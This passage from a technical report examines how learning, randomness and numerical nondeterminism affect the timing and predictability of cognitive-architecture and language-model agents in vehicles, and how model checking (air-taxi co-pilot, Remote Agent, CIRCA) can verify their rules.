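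They measured the effect on eight small tasks. In a magic-square puzzle, five chunks reduced the number of actions by a factor of 6.6 but made each action 25 times slower, so total matching time rose fourfold. In a puzzle about placing two chess queens, three chunks tripled the matching time. In four other tasks, the chunks took little time to match, and matching time fell to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level.

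Only four of the several dozen tasks that people had programmed in Soar were found to have expensive chunks. This is reassuring for average performance, but a worst-case execution time has to cover the rare cases too. A chunk's length is also a poor predictor of whether it will be expensive. Expensive chunks had 23 conditions on average and the others had 18, and the two groups overlapped.

Tambe and colleagues proposed allowing each attribute only one value. On the grid, each point would then have separate labels for its neighbours above, below, left and right, instead of one label for all four. The search no longer branches, and the chunk needs four tokens instead of 340. In the magic-square task, this reduced the run time after chunking from 18.7 seconds to 2.7 seconds.

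The restriction makes the new chunk less general. It covers only one sequence of directions, such as up, right, up, right, so the agent needs 25 such chunks to cover what the original covered. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* similarly objects that the restriction can require many more rules for the same task. The restriction also makes the time a rule takes proportional to its number of conditions but does not limit that number, so it does not guarantee that a rule finishes within a fixed time.

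Tambe and colleagues rejected a time-out, which might seem simpler, because it could stop a rule that controls an important device at a critical moment. This is a serious objection for a vehicle, and one reason why designs that protect deadlines do not rely on the rule matcher for urgent control.

### Why many cheap rules can slow every cycle

An agent can also slow down as it accumulates chunks. In one of the grid experiments, 142 chunks, each needing little computation, together roughly doubled the time per action. Doorenbos studied the same effect on a much larger scale, in seven Soar systems that each learned more than 100,000 rules. Their tasks included assembling circuit boards, scheduling a factory and classifying aircraft.

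Learning changes both what an agent does and how many rules it has. To separate the two effects, Doorenbos recorded 100,000 changes to each system's working memory and replayed the same sequence with different numbers of rules loaded. With ordinary Rete, matching time rose about tenfold between 10,000 and 100,000 rules in every system.

This was surprising because earlier studies had suggested that matching time hardly depends on the number of rules. Those studies covered handwritten systems of about 100 to 1,000 rules, in which a change to one fact affected only 20 or 30 rules. In Doorenbos's systems it affected around 10,000, because learned rules tend to be similar and test the same facts. Most of the extra work was futile. With 100,000 rules, each change triggered about 6,300 attempts to join facts when one side had none to join, and only 14 when both sides had some.

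Doorenbos's improved algorithm, Rete/UL, temporarily disconnects parts of the network that have nothing to join. With 100,000 rules it was between 44 and 225 times faster than Rete. He then gave each system a set of test problems before and after it learned its rules, and measured the processor time in seconds:

| System and task | Rete, before learning | Rete, after | Rete/UL, before learning | Rete/UL, after |
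|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Assembler (circuit boards) | 805 | 1,641 | 756 | 175 |
| Dispatcher (messages) | 2,330 | 3,253 | 1,950 | 574 |
| Merle (factory scheduling) | 1,256 | 13,278 | 959 | 624 |
| Sched (job scheduling) | 343 | 5,531 | 276 | 214 |
| Radar (aircraft classification) | 41 | 1,614 | 32 | 153 |
| SCA-Fixed (learning categories) | 55 | 2,678 | 55 | 67 |
| SCA-Random (learning categories) | 57 | 2,254 | 55 | 113 |

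Learning made all seven systems slower with Rete. With Rete/UL, it made the first four faster, as their designers had intended. The other three, which learn in order to classify more accurately, still slowed down, Radar by a factor of nearly five.

The two SCA systems are the most instructive for an assessor. They represent facts the same way and learn the same kind of rule, but SCA-Fixed always attends to the features of its examples in the same order, while SCA-Random picks a different order each time. With Rete/UL, matching time showed no significant rise in SCA-Fixed even after a million rules, but in SCA-Random it kept growing in proportion to the number of rules. Doorenbos concluded that a designer cannot predict matching time from the representation alone and also needs to know which rules the system will learn. If an agent learns in service, nobody can know those rules at the time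 of approval.

These experiments ran on a workstation from the early 1990s, so the ratios are more useful today than the absolute times. They also measured typical times. Doorenbos did not claim an upper limit, and expected every matching algorithm to have very bad worst cases. *Constant-Time Pattern Matching for Real-Time Production Systems* (1989) had already argued that speed alone is not enough for a system that must respond in a fixed time, and that parts of the matching process need a constant time limit. Laird's more recent report of 50-millisecond cycles with millions of stored items is encouraging, but it covers only agents that people have run, not every set of rules an agent might learn.

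### Learned preferences

Reinforcement learning changes the numbers attached to existing choices. For each operator $a$ in a situation $s$, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward it can expect from choosing that operator. After it acts, receives a reward $r$ and selects its next operator $a'$ in the new situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,].$$

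The expression in brackets is the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. This version of the rule is called Sarsa. A common alternative, Q-learning, uses the best available next operator instead of the one the agent selected.

The update contains no random term, so it does not harm determinism. It also has little effect on timing, provided that it only adjusts numbers in rules the agent already has. But it makes actions less predictable, because a small change in a number can reverse a choice. An agent that combines the update with chunking also acquires the timing problem. *Generating Rescheduling Knowledge using Reinforcement Learning in a Cognitive Architecture* (2018) describes a Soar agent that uses both to repair factory schedules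 after disturbances.

A small numerical example illustrates the kind of disagreement described earlier between two identical air taxis. Two survey boats run the same code, and each morning must pass an island on the north or the south side. Both start with an estimate of 0.50 for north and 0.45 for south, and always choose the side with the higher estimate. The learning rate is 0.2. A boat receives a reward of 1 if it arrives on time and 0 if it is late. The task then ends, so there is no future reward to add.

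On the first morning both boats go north. Boat 1 arrives on time, but a fishing fleet delays Boat 2. Both boats arrive on time on the next two mornings.

| | Boat 1: north | Boat 1: south | Boat 2: north | Boat 2: south |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After morning 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| After morning 2 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| After morning 3 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

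On the fourth morning the boats receive identical sensor data, but Boat 1 goes north and Boat 2 goes south. Neither has a fault or has used a random number. If an engineer copied Boat 2's estimates into Boat 1, Boat 1 would go south too. But if the two agents were redundant copies meant to check each other, a simple comparison would report a failure.

The single delay may also have a lasting effect. As long as the southern route keeps Boat 2 on time, the boat will not take the northern route again and so will not detect that the fishing fleet has left.

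### Growing memories

Two identical agents can come to behave differently even if their rules and preferences stay the same. When a Soar agent queries its semantic memory, the architecture returns the best match, with a bias towards facts the agent has used recently or often. Using the memory therefore affects later retrievals, even if the agent adds nothing new to it. Two aircraft with the same list of landing sites might retrieve different ones for the same query because their agents have looked up those sites at different times.

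Episodic memory grows faster. An agent that makes 20 decisions a second and stores a snapshot of each will accumulate about 1.7 million snapshots a day, or 52 million in a month. Any of them might influence a later decision. Searching for a match can also take longer as the store grows, and the computer will eventually run out of space unless the agent discards some snapshots. A rule for forgetting limits the size of the store but creates another way for history to affect behaviour, because the agent may have discarded an episode that would have changed its choice.

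None of this is random, but a copy of memory saved for replay has to include the records of when the agent used each fact. As memory grows, the agent's actions become harder to predict, and so does its timing unless the developer limits the computation each search can use.

### Deliberate randomness

ACT-R does include randomness on purpose. It gives each stored fact $i$ an activation, and retrieves the fact with the highest activation among those that fit the request, provided that it exceeds a threshold:

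$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji} + \varepsilon, \qquad B_i = \ln \sum_k t_k^{-d}.$$

Here $t_k$ is the time since the $k$th use of the fact, and $d$, usually 0.5, sets how quickly the effect of each use fades. The sum over $j$ adds activation from whatever the agent is attending to, where $W_j$ is the attention given to item $j$ and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of its association with the fact. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random noise from a bell-shaped logistic distribution.

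The noise can change which fact ACT-R retrieves. If the correct fact's activation is 0.5 higher than a competitor's before noise is added, and the noise has a scale of 0.25, ACT-R will retrieve the competitor about one time in five. In ACT-R's standard equations, the simulated retrieval time also depends on activation, so the noise affects timing too.

This makes sense in a model of human memory, because people forget things and mix them up. A vehicle does not need to imitate those errors, and a developer can set the noise to zero.

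Exploration is harder to give up. Many learning agents occasionally choose at random to find out whether a neglected option is better than estimated, which is how Boat 2 might rediscover the northern route. But this means the agent sometimes takes an action it currently rates as worse. If it explores in 1% of its decisions and makes 20 decisions a second, it will explore about once every five seconds.

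Both kinds of randomness make behaviour less deterministic, although a developer can restore determinism by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random sequence. The defence suggested earlier for Soar's random choice between equally good operators was to show that every option is safe. That works less well here, because the reward from a random choice changes the agent's preferences and so affects its choices long afterwards.

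### Modules and sensors that run at the same time

Some variation in behaviour comes from the timing of sensor data. A camera, a laser scanner and a satellite receiver each produce data at their own rate, while Soar reads its inputs once per decision cycle. The agent can act on a warning in the current cycle if it arrives just before Soar reads its inputs, but a warning that arrives a millisecond after the reading has to wait for the next cycle. With a 50-millisecond cycle, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers about another metre during that delay.

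ACT-R has a similar issue. Its modules for vision, memory and movement work in parallel, so the rule that fires next can depend on which module finishes first.

As with the altimeter and its filter, the vehicle as a whole is then not deterministic even if its software is. To replay an incident, engineers need to know both each reading and the cycle in which it reached the agent. Learning can magnify a difference of one cycle. If the late warning causes an impasse that an earlier one would have avoided, the agent may acquire a permanent new rule. Slow matching increases the problem because a longer cycle leaves more time for the world to change between readings.

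### Agents built on language models

In an agent built on a language model, much of the variation comes from the way the model produces text. It works one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature $T$ controls how often it picks a less likely one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how one different token can lead to a different command, which produces a different observation and changes the rest of the task. It also notes that the draw is repeatable if the seed, the model, its input, the sampling method and the numerical calculations are all the same.

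At temperature zero, the same input often does not give the same output every time, even though the software takes the token with the highest score and makes no random draw.

Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total, because each addition can lose digits to rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the example of a computer that keeps only three significant digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which the computer stores as 1,250.

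A server can return different results for the same request because it processes many users' requests together, and its software adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab and *LLM-42* (2026) both give this explanation. The server is deterministic if its inputs include everybody's requests, but each user sees only their own. Engineers often attribute the variation to processor cores that work at once and finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause. When its researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit.

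Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by running one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and got 80 different answers. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built the same approach into it.

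*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often batching changes the top-scoring token. The researchers ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared 32,640 predictions. Batching changed 320 predictions in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, 45 in float16, which is more precise, and none in the 32-bit format. No predictions changed in any format when they ran the text alone twice.

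Only about 1% of tokens changed, but a single changed token can alter everything that follows. On a set of mathematics problems, 53.8% of the model's answers differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Extra training to make the model favour its first choice more strongly reduced this to 38.1%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Other remedies need more computing power. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that batch-invariant arithmetic causes up to a twofold slowdown, and 32-bit arithmetic needs about twice the memory and computation. Even 32-bit arithmetic doesn't guarantee identical output, because, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes, higher precision makes rounding errors smaller without eliminating them. If the predictions were independent, finding no changes in 32,640 of them would show with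 95% confidence only that the rate of changes is below about one in 11,000.

Testing can easily miss the problem. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with 512-token passages, the gap between the top two scores was the same at every batch size they tried. With 384-token passages, the gap changed in more than half of the predictions at batch sizes of 8 and 16. A developer who tested only 512-token passages would wrongly conclude that the system was deterministic.

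A vehicle that runs its own model and handles one request at a time should avoid batching effects, since the repeated solo runs always matched. But a different graphics processor or software version may give different results, so tests on a laboratory computer may not reproduce behaviour on board. Setting a seed does not solve the numerical problem either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes it as a shift in the token probabilities, which can also affect output when the temperature is above zero.

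Deterministic inference, meaning arithmetic that gives the same result whatever else the server is doing, deals with only part of the variation in such an agent:

| Source of variation | Does deterministic inference remove it? | What else can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size and order of addition | Yes, on the same hardware and software | Running each request alone |
| Random choice of tokens | No | A fixed seed, or temperature zero |
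| Memory kept between tasks | No | Saving and restoring the memory |
| Live sensor data and outside tools | No | Recording and replaying the data |
| A new version of the model | No | Keeping the old version |

Memory kept between tasks raises the same problem as the two boats. Many language-model agents write notes for themselves and later add the relevant ones to the model's input. Suppose one vehicle's agent has noted that its laser scanner is unreliable in rain, while an identical vehicle has never driven in rain. On the next wet day, the two models will receive the same sensor data with different notes, and may produce different actions even though their arithmetic is deterministic. Hydari and Iqbal would say that the engineers have not repeated the same model call. Saving the notes allows replay, but prediction is harder than it was for the boats, because a note can contain any sentence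 the model can write. With the boats, an engineer could set upper and lower limits on the estimates and test the choices at each end.

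## Formal verification of the agent's rules

Tests can only sample what an agent might do. When the agent's knowledge is a set of rules, engineers can also describe the rules mathematically and have a computer check every behaviour the description allows. This is called model checking, and it is one of the formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for verifying software.

A model consists of states and transitions. Each state gives a value to every variable, and each transition leads to a state that may come next. The checker starts from every permitted initial state and follows the transitions until it finds no new states. Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$) to ordinary logic.

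Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, distinguish three possible results. The checker may prove that the model always meets the requirement. It may find a violation and print a counterexample, which lists the steps that lead to the violation. Or it may fail to explore the whole model, leaving open whether the requirement is always met. A counterexample does not always mean the software is wrong, since the engineer may have made a mistake in the requirement or the model.

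Incomplete exploration of the states is a constant risk because each added variable multiplies their number. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 1,024 states, and thirty allow about a billion. When Humphrey and Muñoz studied the decision software of a NASA drone system, they kept their model manageable by including only three components and fixing the length of the flight plan.

### From a Soar rule to a checked property

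The air-taxi co-pilot is the best-documented example for Soar. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a program that translates the co-pilot's rules into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker that handles real numbers as well as yes-or-no variables. One rule proposes the operator "takeoff" if the current task is take-off, the aircraft is in vertical flight and the throttle is below 0.9.

The translator first collects every variable the rules use. Soar stores its working memory as a graph, so a rule reaches the throttle reading by following several links from the current state. The translator replaces that path with a single variable name. It must also infer each variable's type (integer, real number or one of a list of words), because Soar does not require programmers to declare it.

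The translator then creates two phases, "start" and "run", to imitate the way Soar selects an operator and then applies it. The conditions of each rule become a guard, which is a test that must succeed before a transition can happen. For the take-off rule the result is

$$\text{phase}=\text{run}\;\wedge\;\text{task}=\text{takeoff}\;\wedge\;\text{mode}=\text{vertical}\;\wedge\;\text{throttle}<0.9\;\Rightarrow\;\text{operator}'=\text{takeoff},$$

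where the prime marks the value at the next step. If no guard holds, the operator keeps its present value.

The model also needs an aircraft to respond to the agent's commands. Bhattacharyya and colleagues added a simple description taken from a flight simulator, covering matters such as how altitude depends on throttle. They could then ask nuXmv whether a property holds in every reachable state, for example

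$$\Box\,(\text{throttle}\le 1.0).$$

The throttle could exceed 1.0. The agent had conditions for a throttle below 0.9 and above 0.9, but none for exactly 0.9. A simulated flight could easily miss this gap if the readings jumped from 0.89 to 0.91, but a model checker has to check the value in between.

### What the air-taxi proofs cover

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries on the unreliable-sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing. One important property was that the agent does not switch sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. In simplified form, they wrote it as

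$$(\text{replacement sensor}=\text{none})\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;(\text{pilot agrees}\;\wedge\;\text{a sensor exceeds its error limit}).$$

nuXmv proved it, but the formula is narrower than the sentence. It places no restriction on the agent after the first time the pilot agrees, so it does not rule out a second, unauthorised switch. In standard temporal logic, "p until q" also requires q to happen eventually. A flight on which every sensor works would therefore violate the formula, and the proof can only be about a model in which a sensor always fails and the pilot always agrees in the end. That is reasonable for analysing one scenario, but it is not a proof about every flight.

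The proofs are also limited to behaviour that the description of the aircraft allows. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues left this description out, nuXmv produced counterexamples such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle, and a sensor that failed but recovered before the agent had diagnosed the fault. Engineers are right to exclude the first because it is physically absurd. The second seems quite possible for a GPS receiver passing between tall buildings, so an assessor would want to know why the model excludes it.

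The whole exercise, including simulation, revealed nine errors: five in the agent's design, two in the requirements and two in the translation. The most serious was probably that the agent did not check whether a replacement sensor was reliable before recommending it. One translation error gave some variables the wrong type, so nuXmv "proved" properties that should have failed. The team noticed because the proofs finished immediately. A less obvious mistake of this kind could leave a false proof in a safety case.

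The translator also simplifies how Soar chooses between operators. It recognises only two levels of priority, far fewer than Soar's preferences can express. It lists the possible operators with the prioritised ones first, and nuXmv takes the first whose guard holds. If two operators tie, the model always takes the one higher on the list, whereas Soar might choose either at random or reach an impasse. The proof would then cover only one of the real agent's possible behaviours. This makes no difference for a small agent whose operators never tie.

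nuXmv also counts steps and not milliseconds, so these proofs cannot show that a warning comes in time. The team did encounter one timing fault, in which the agent repeated an operation because its first command had not yet taken effect. They cured it by storing a copy of each command.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues modelled the pilot and the agent together, at a level above the agent's rules. They gave each a contract stating what it will do if its inputs meet certain conditions, and proved nine properties of the team from these contracts. One property is that the sensor in use does not change if the pilot disagrees with an alert. Contracts make large systems easier to verify because engineers can check each part separately. But the agent did not match its contract exactly. For example, the contract refers to a "recommended sensor", a concept the Soar agent did not have, so the researchers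 had to translate the intent of some requirements instead of their exact meaning.

A contract cannot guarantee what a pilot will do. Ganeriwala and colleagues later examined what happens if the pilot does not answer an alert, and two of the team's requirements failed. One was that the pilot responds. The other failed in a two-step counterexample in which the aircraft kept using a sensor that the agent had judged unreliable, although a reliable one was available. Their simulated agent can switch sensors itself if the pilot has not answered after five seconds and the error is within a safety threshold.

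### Other translations of Soar and ACT-R

In 2018, Bhattacharyya, Neogi and others had already automated a translation from Soar to Uppaal, a checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Their example was a co-pilot agent with 15 rules that made the standard callouts during an airliner's take-off and handled an engine failure. Each rule became a small automaton with a guarded transition from "Start" to "Run". A scheduler triggered the automata whose guards held, and repeated this until the agent reached its goal.

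The translator supported two of the twelve kinds of preference and no arithmetic in a rule's actions. Uppaal proved, for example, that the agent responds correctly when an engine failure at low speed means the take-off must be abandoned. It also found an error in a counter that the programmers had added. The counter kept increasing while the agent waited for new data, and would exceed its permitted range if none arrived for long enough. Simulation had missed the error because new data had always arrived before the counter reached its limit.

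The counter was there to prevent an impasse while the agent had nothing new to act on. Soar learns chunks from impasses, so the programmers had made the agent easier to verify partly by avoiding the situations in which it would learn.

*How to Soar with CSP* (O'Halloran, 2008), from an earlier project at the British defence company QinetiQ, describes a subset of Soar designed for formal analysis and a prototype translator into CSP, a notation for processes that communicate by exchanging events. The FDR2 checker then analysed the translated version. The project also identified "healthiness conditions" that any Soar agent should meet. It went further towards hardware than the later studies by producing a verifiable implementation on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits developers can configure. O'Halloran's summary does not list individual properties or errors, so the results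 are hard to compare with those of the later studies.

The other two translations verify a model of the rules, so their results hold only if the Soar software executes the rules as modelled, and that software may have faults. The chip addresses this weakness. A verified implementation of a small subset of Soar removes much of the doubt, but it lacks the features outside that subset.

ACT-R is harder to translate because it has a well-developed psychological theory but no official mathematical definition of how its software runs. Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski therefore wrote a formal model of the architecture before translating ACT-R programs into timed automata and testing how well automatic searches for defects scaled. *Abstraction of Analytical Models from Cognitive Models of Human Control* (Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues, 2015) derives simpler mathematical models from an ACT-R model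 of people controlling robot swarms. ACT-R represents the human operator here, so a proof would concern how people and machines interact and would not certify an ACT-R agent as the controller.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Another way to avoid translation errors is to check the program itself. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, did this for a simulated unmanned aircraft. Its controlling agent, the Executive, stores beliefs (entries in its database, such as "there is an intruder aircraft"), goals (such as "complete the mission") and plans that specify what to do when a belief or goal changes.

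The checker, Agent JPF, runs the agent program and explores each branch whenever more than one thing could happen next. This can take minutes, hours or even days, whereas checking a separate model with an ordinary model checker takes seconds. To limit the branching, the Executive requests information from each subsystem in turn, so that Agent JPF does not have to explore every order in which messages could arrive.

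Webster and colleagues checked 23 properties, based on the legal Rules of the Air and on interviews with experts about good airmanship. One property is

$$\Box\,(B\,\text{intruder}\;\rightarrow\;\Diamond\,B\,\text{emergency avoidance}),$$

where $B$ means that the agent believes what follows. If the Executive ever believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency-avoidance phase. Webster and colleagues use this one formula for three different rules: to turn right when approaching another aircraft head-on, to take all possible measures against a collision, and not to fly dangerously close.

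Much of the safety therefore depends on other components. The sensor must detect the intruder, the route planner must choose a turn to the right, and the flight controls must carry it out. Webster and colleagues state these assumptions. Another weakness is that "eventually" sets no deadline, so the formula would still hold if the Executive began its avoidance manoeuvre after the collision.

They dealt with part of this problem by adding distance and time to the model of the surroundings. This let them prove that the aircraft keeps at least 500 feet from an intruder, whereas with the simpler model they could prove only that the Executive reacts to an alert about another object within 500 feet. The stronger result depends on how well the model describes real flight. Engineers can compare simulated flights with the model's predictions, correct the model and run the checker again.

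In one case, the checker found that an early version of the Executive violated a requirement. The team traced the fault, repaired the program and proved the property for the new version. Proofs about the old version did not automatically apply to the new one. When people make every change, verifying each new version takes time but poses no problem in principle.

### The Remote Agent and code written later

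Agent JPF is based on Java PathFinder, which grew out of NASA's work on the Remote Agent, an AI system that briefly controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft in May 1999. The Remote Agent had a planner, a fault-diagnosis component, and an Executive that carried out the plans by running many tasks at once.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that a team at NASA's Ames Research Center model-checked part of the Executive in 1997. The team wrote by hand a 500-line model of about 3,000 lines of code, which took 12 person-weeks. Checking it took about a week, with individual runs of 20 seconds or less. They found five errors, four of them concurrency errors, which occur only when tasks interrupt each other at particular moments.

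One error was in a task that checked for inconsistencies between the spacecraft's condition and the conditions that other tasks relied on. After each check, the task read a counter to see whether anything had changed in the meantime. If nothing had, it went to sleep until the next change. If a change occurred after the task read the counter but before it fell asleep, it would miss the signal and sleep while the inconsistency remained. The fix was to prevent interruptions between reading the counter and going to sleep.

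On 17 May 1999, the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by the next morning, when the Executive stopped because two tasks were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. A task had missed a signal that arrived between its check and its wait, the same error pattern as in 1997 but in a different part of the code. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the error.

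The operators found the cause the same day. They wrote a repair but did not send it to the spacecraft, because they had not tested it enough and thought the fault very unlikely to recur. The Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives on the Friday.

The Ames team then tried to find the error independently over a weekend. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group, who did not know where the first suspected the error, built a model and found the deadlock with Java PathFinder. This is good evidence that model checking can find dangerous errors that testing misses, but weaker evidence that the checker could have found this one without expert help, because people in both groups recognised the pattern from 1997.

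The earlier work had missed the fault because its purpose was to evaluate model checking, not to approve the Remote Agent, and it covered only part of the Executive. The programmers wrote the faulty code after that work had finished. Similarly, a rule that Soar learns in service is added after verification, but without a programmer deciding to add it.

### Rules learned after the proof

A proof about a rule set holds for that set. Suppose that an agent might learn any of 30 known rules, in any combination. There are then

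$$2^{30}=1{,}073{,}741{,}824$$

possible rule sets. Checking only the set before learning and the set with all 30 rules would not be enough, because a rule can be dangerous without another that corrects it.

Take a drone that has lost its radio link near a hill. Its original rules mark holding altitude as the best option. It might learn rule A, which rates descending as better than holding altitude, and rule B, which rejects descending when there is high ground ahead. Soar removes rejected options first, then compares better with worse, and only then looks for options marked as best. The outcomes are:

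| Rules learned so far | What the drone does near the hill |
|---|---|
| Neither | Holds altitude |
| A only | Descends towards the hill |
| B only | Holds altitude |
| A and B | Holds altitude |

The drone is safe before it learns anything and after it has learned both rules. If it learns A first, it is unsafe until it learns B.

Model checking can sometimes handle a large number of possible rule sets, because the checker need not examine them one at a time. An engineer can add a yes-or-no variable for whether the agent has each candidate rule and leave its value open. Some checkers can then analyse large groups of combinations together. But this requires a complete list of candidate rules, which the developer of a realistic agent is unlikely to have before the agent enters service.

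Carvalho, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Intelligent Systems*, extended the Uppaal method to an agent that learns. They prove the translation correct and describe the method as independent of the mechanism that generates the rules. That makes sense because a chunk has the same form as a handwritten rule, so the translator can treat both alike. However, a learned rule can't be translated until the agent has generated it.

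*Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, by Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues in the same research programme, shows what the agent learned. A drone that loses its link starts a timer and, over inhabited areas, returns to base if the link is still down when the timer runs out. The original timers were one minute and eight minutes, and over lightly populated areas the instructions overlapped, so either might apply. The agent learned to use timers of two and four minutes as well, and to prefer the shorter ones. One of its chunks amounts to a rule to prefer the two-minute option when two-minute and four-minute options are both available.

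Neogi and colleagues interpret this as learning to check more often whether the drone is about to cross a populated area. But the chunk does not mention population, or even a lost link, so it would apply wherever the agent had to choose between options with those two timer lengths, including in a procedure where the longer wait was safer.

They used Uppaal to verify five requirements for the emergency procedures, such as turning back when the one-minute timer expires over a populated area. A sixth requirement was that learned rules resolve ties between operators. They checked it in two parts, which took an average of 1.2 and 20.9 seconds on a laptop. This requirement concerns whether the agent uses what it has learned, and meeting it would not by itself show that the learned choice is safe.

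These times come from one small agent, which is too little evidence for Neogi and colleagues' claim that the approach scales. Repeating the 20.9-second check for each of the $2^{30}$ rule sets would take the same laptop about 700 years. They also describe expanding the model's execution traces to include potential learning, but do not specify which future rules this covers. They clearly provide a way to verify chunks after the agent has learned them.

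Formal verification can be applied to rules that an agent learns before deployment. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues propose that a Soar agent learn offline how to work through a pilot's checklist. Engineers would formally verify the new rules before giving them to the agent that flies. Those rules would not change in flight, so the proof would still apply to them. Checking a new rule during operation is harder because Soar can use a chunk, a rule it has just learned, immediately. A 21-second check spans about 400 decision cycles of 50 milliseconds each.

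The learning version of the air-taxi co-pilot is a more favourable case. Its contracts cover the exchange of alerts and answers between agent and pilot, but the architecture model does not represent how an answer changes later alerts. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested this effect in simulation with a scripted pilot. This pilot rewarded or penalised the agent according to fixed preferences, but a real pilot may be less consistent.

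Yet the co-pilot learns only whether to warn the pilot for each of three sensors in each of two ranges of error. These six yes-or-no choices give $2^6=64$ possible patterns of alerts. Verifiers could leave all six choices open in a model and check the team's safety requirements for every pattern, including those the agent passes through while it is still learning. The published contracts do not go that far, but such a check looks feasible because the designers fixed in advance what the agent could learn.

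Pyrgies's more ambitious 2020 proposal, *Towards DO-178C certification of adaptive learning UAV agents*, argues that a learning drone agent built on a cognitive architecture could be certified under the existing DO-178C process using three companion documents: DO-333 on formal methods, DO-331 on model-based development and DO-330 on software tool qualification. The planned test case was a drone that neutralises rogue drones near airports. However, the article is a plan for a doctoral dissertation that was expected to be finished by the end of 2022, and it does not report a certified agent or a completed proof.

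Its inclusion of tool qualification is still sensible. If a developer relies on an automatic translator and checker instead of human review, the authority needs evidence that those tools do not hide errors. That evidence would have to rule out faults like the wrongly typed variables in the air-taxi study, which made false properties appear true.

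## Separating slow reasoning from real-time control

Most of the proofs described so far include no deadline, and a Soar agent's decision cycle may lengthen as it learns rules that are slow to match. Engineers can try to make the reasoner meet deadlines by restricting how much it searches, or they can let it take as long as it needs and design the system so that nothing urgent waits for it.

### How CIRCA accepts or refuses a plan

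*CIRCA* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1993) took the second approach. CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, has an AI subsystem that plans, a Scheduler that checks whether the plan fits the available time, and a real-time subsystem that carries it out. *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans* (Musliner, Durfee and Shin, 1995) explains CIRCA's guarantees using a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. The arm fails if a part falls off the end of the belt, or if the arm does not press a button within 30 seconds of an emergency light coming on.

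The AI subsystem starts from a model of what can happen. Some changes, such as the light coming on, can occur at any moment. Others take a minimum time, such as the 30 seconds between the light coming on and failure. The planner works forward from the starting state, and wherever the passage of time could lead to failure, it looks for an action quick enough to prevent it. It stops when no path to failure remains in the model. One version of the packing task had more than 5,100 possible states, but the planner had to generate only 330, and the finished plan kept the system within 158.

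The planner turns each reaction into a test-action pair, a rule with timing information attached. Under one such rule, the arm places a part in the box if the part is rectangular and already in the gripper. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5 seconds. The rule must run at least every 11.2 seconds so that the arm has dealt with one part before the next arrives.

The interval matters because the system notices an event only when it next runs the relevant test. In the worst case, the event happens just after a test has read the sensors. If $P$ is the interval between runs and $C$ is the longest time the test and action can take, the reaction may finish as late as $P + C$ after the event. The planner therefore needs

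$$P + C < D,$$

where $D$ is the shortest time in which the event could lead to failure.

The Scheduler then looks for a repeating cycle that runs every reaction often enough. If it finds none, the AI subsystem has to change the plan. It can choose other actions or sensors, make the task easier (by slowing the conveyor, for example), or drop the guarantee for less important reactions, which then run only when there is time to spare.

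The real-time subsystem only runs the accepted cycle, on its own processor, while the AI subsystem prepares the next plan. If a part with an unfamiliar shape arrives, the arm puts it on a table and the AI subsystem works out how to pack it. The system switches to the new plan only in a state that both plans can handle.

### A schedule that fits and one that does not

Musliner and colleagues give an example with two reactions, A and B, which take at most 10 and 100 milliseconds. The system must complete both, one after the other, to remove a danger that could cause failure after 500 milliseconds. Adding the two worst cases gives

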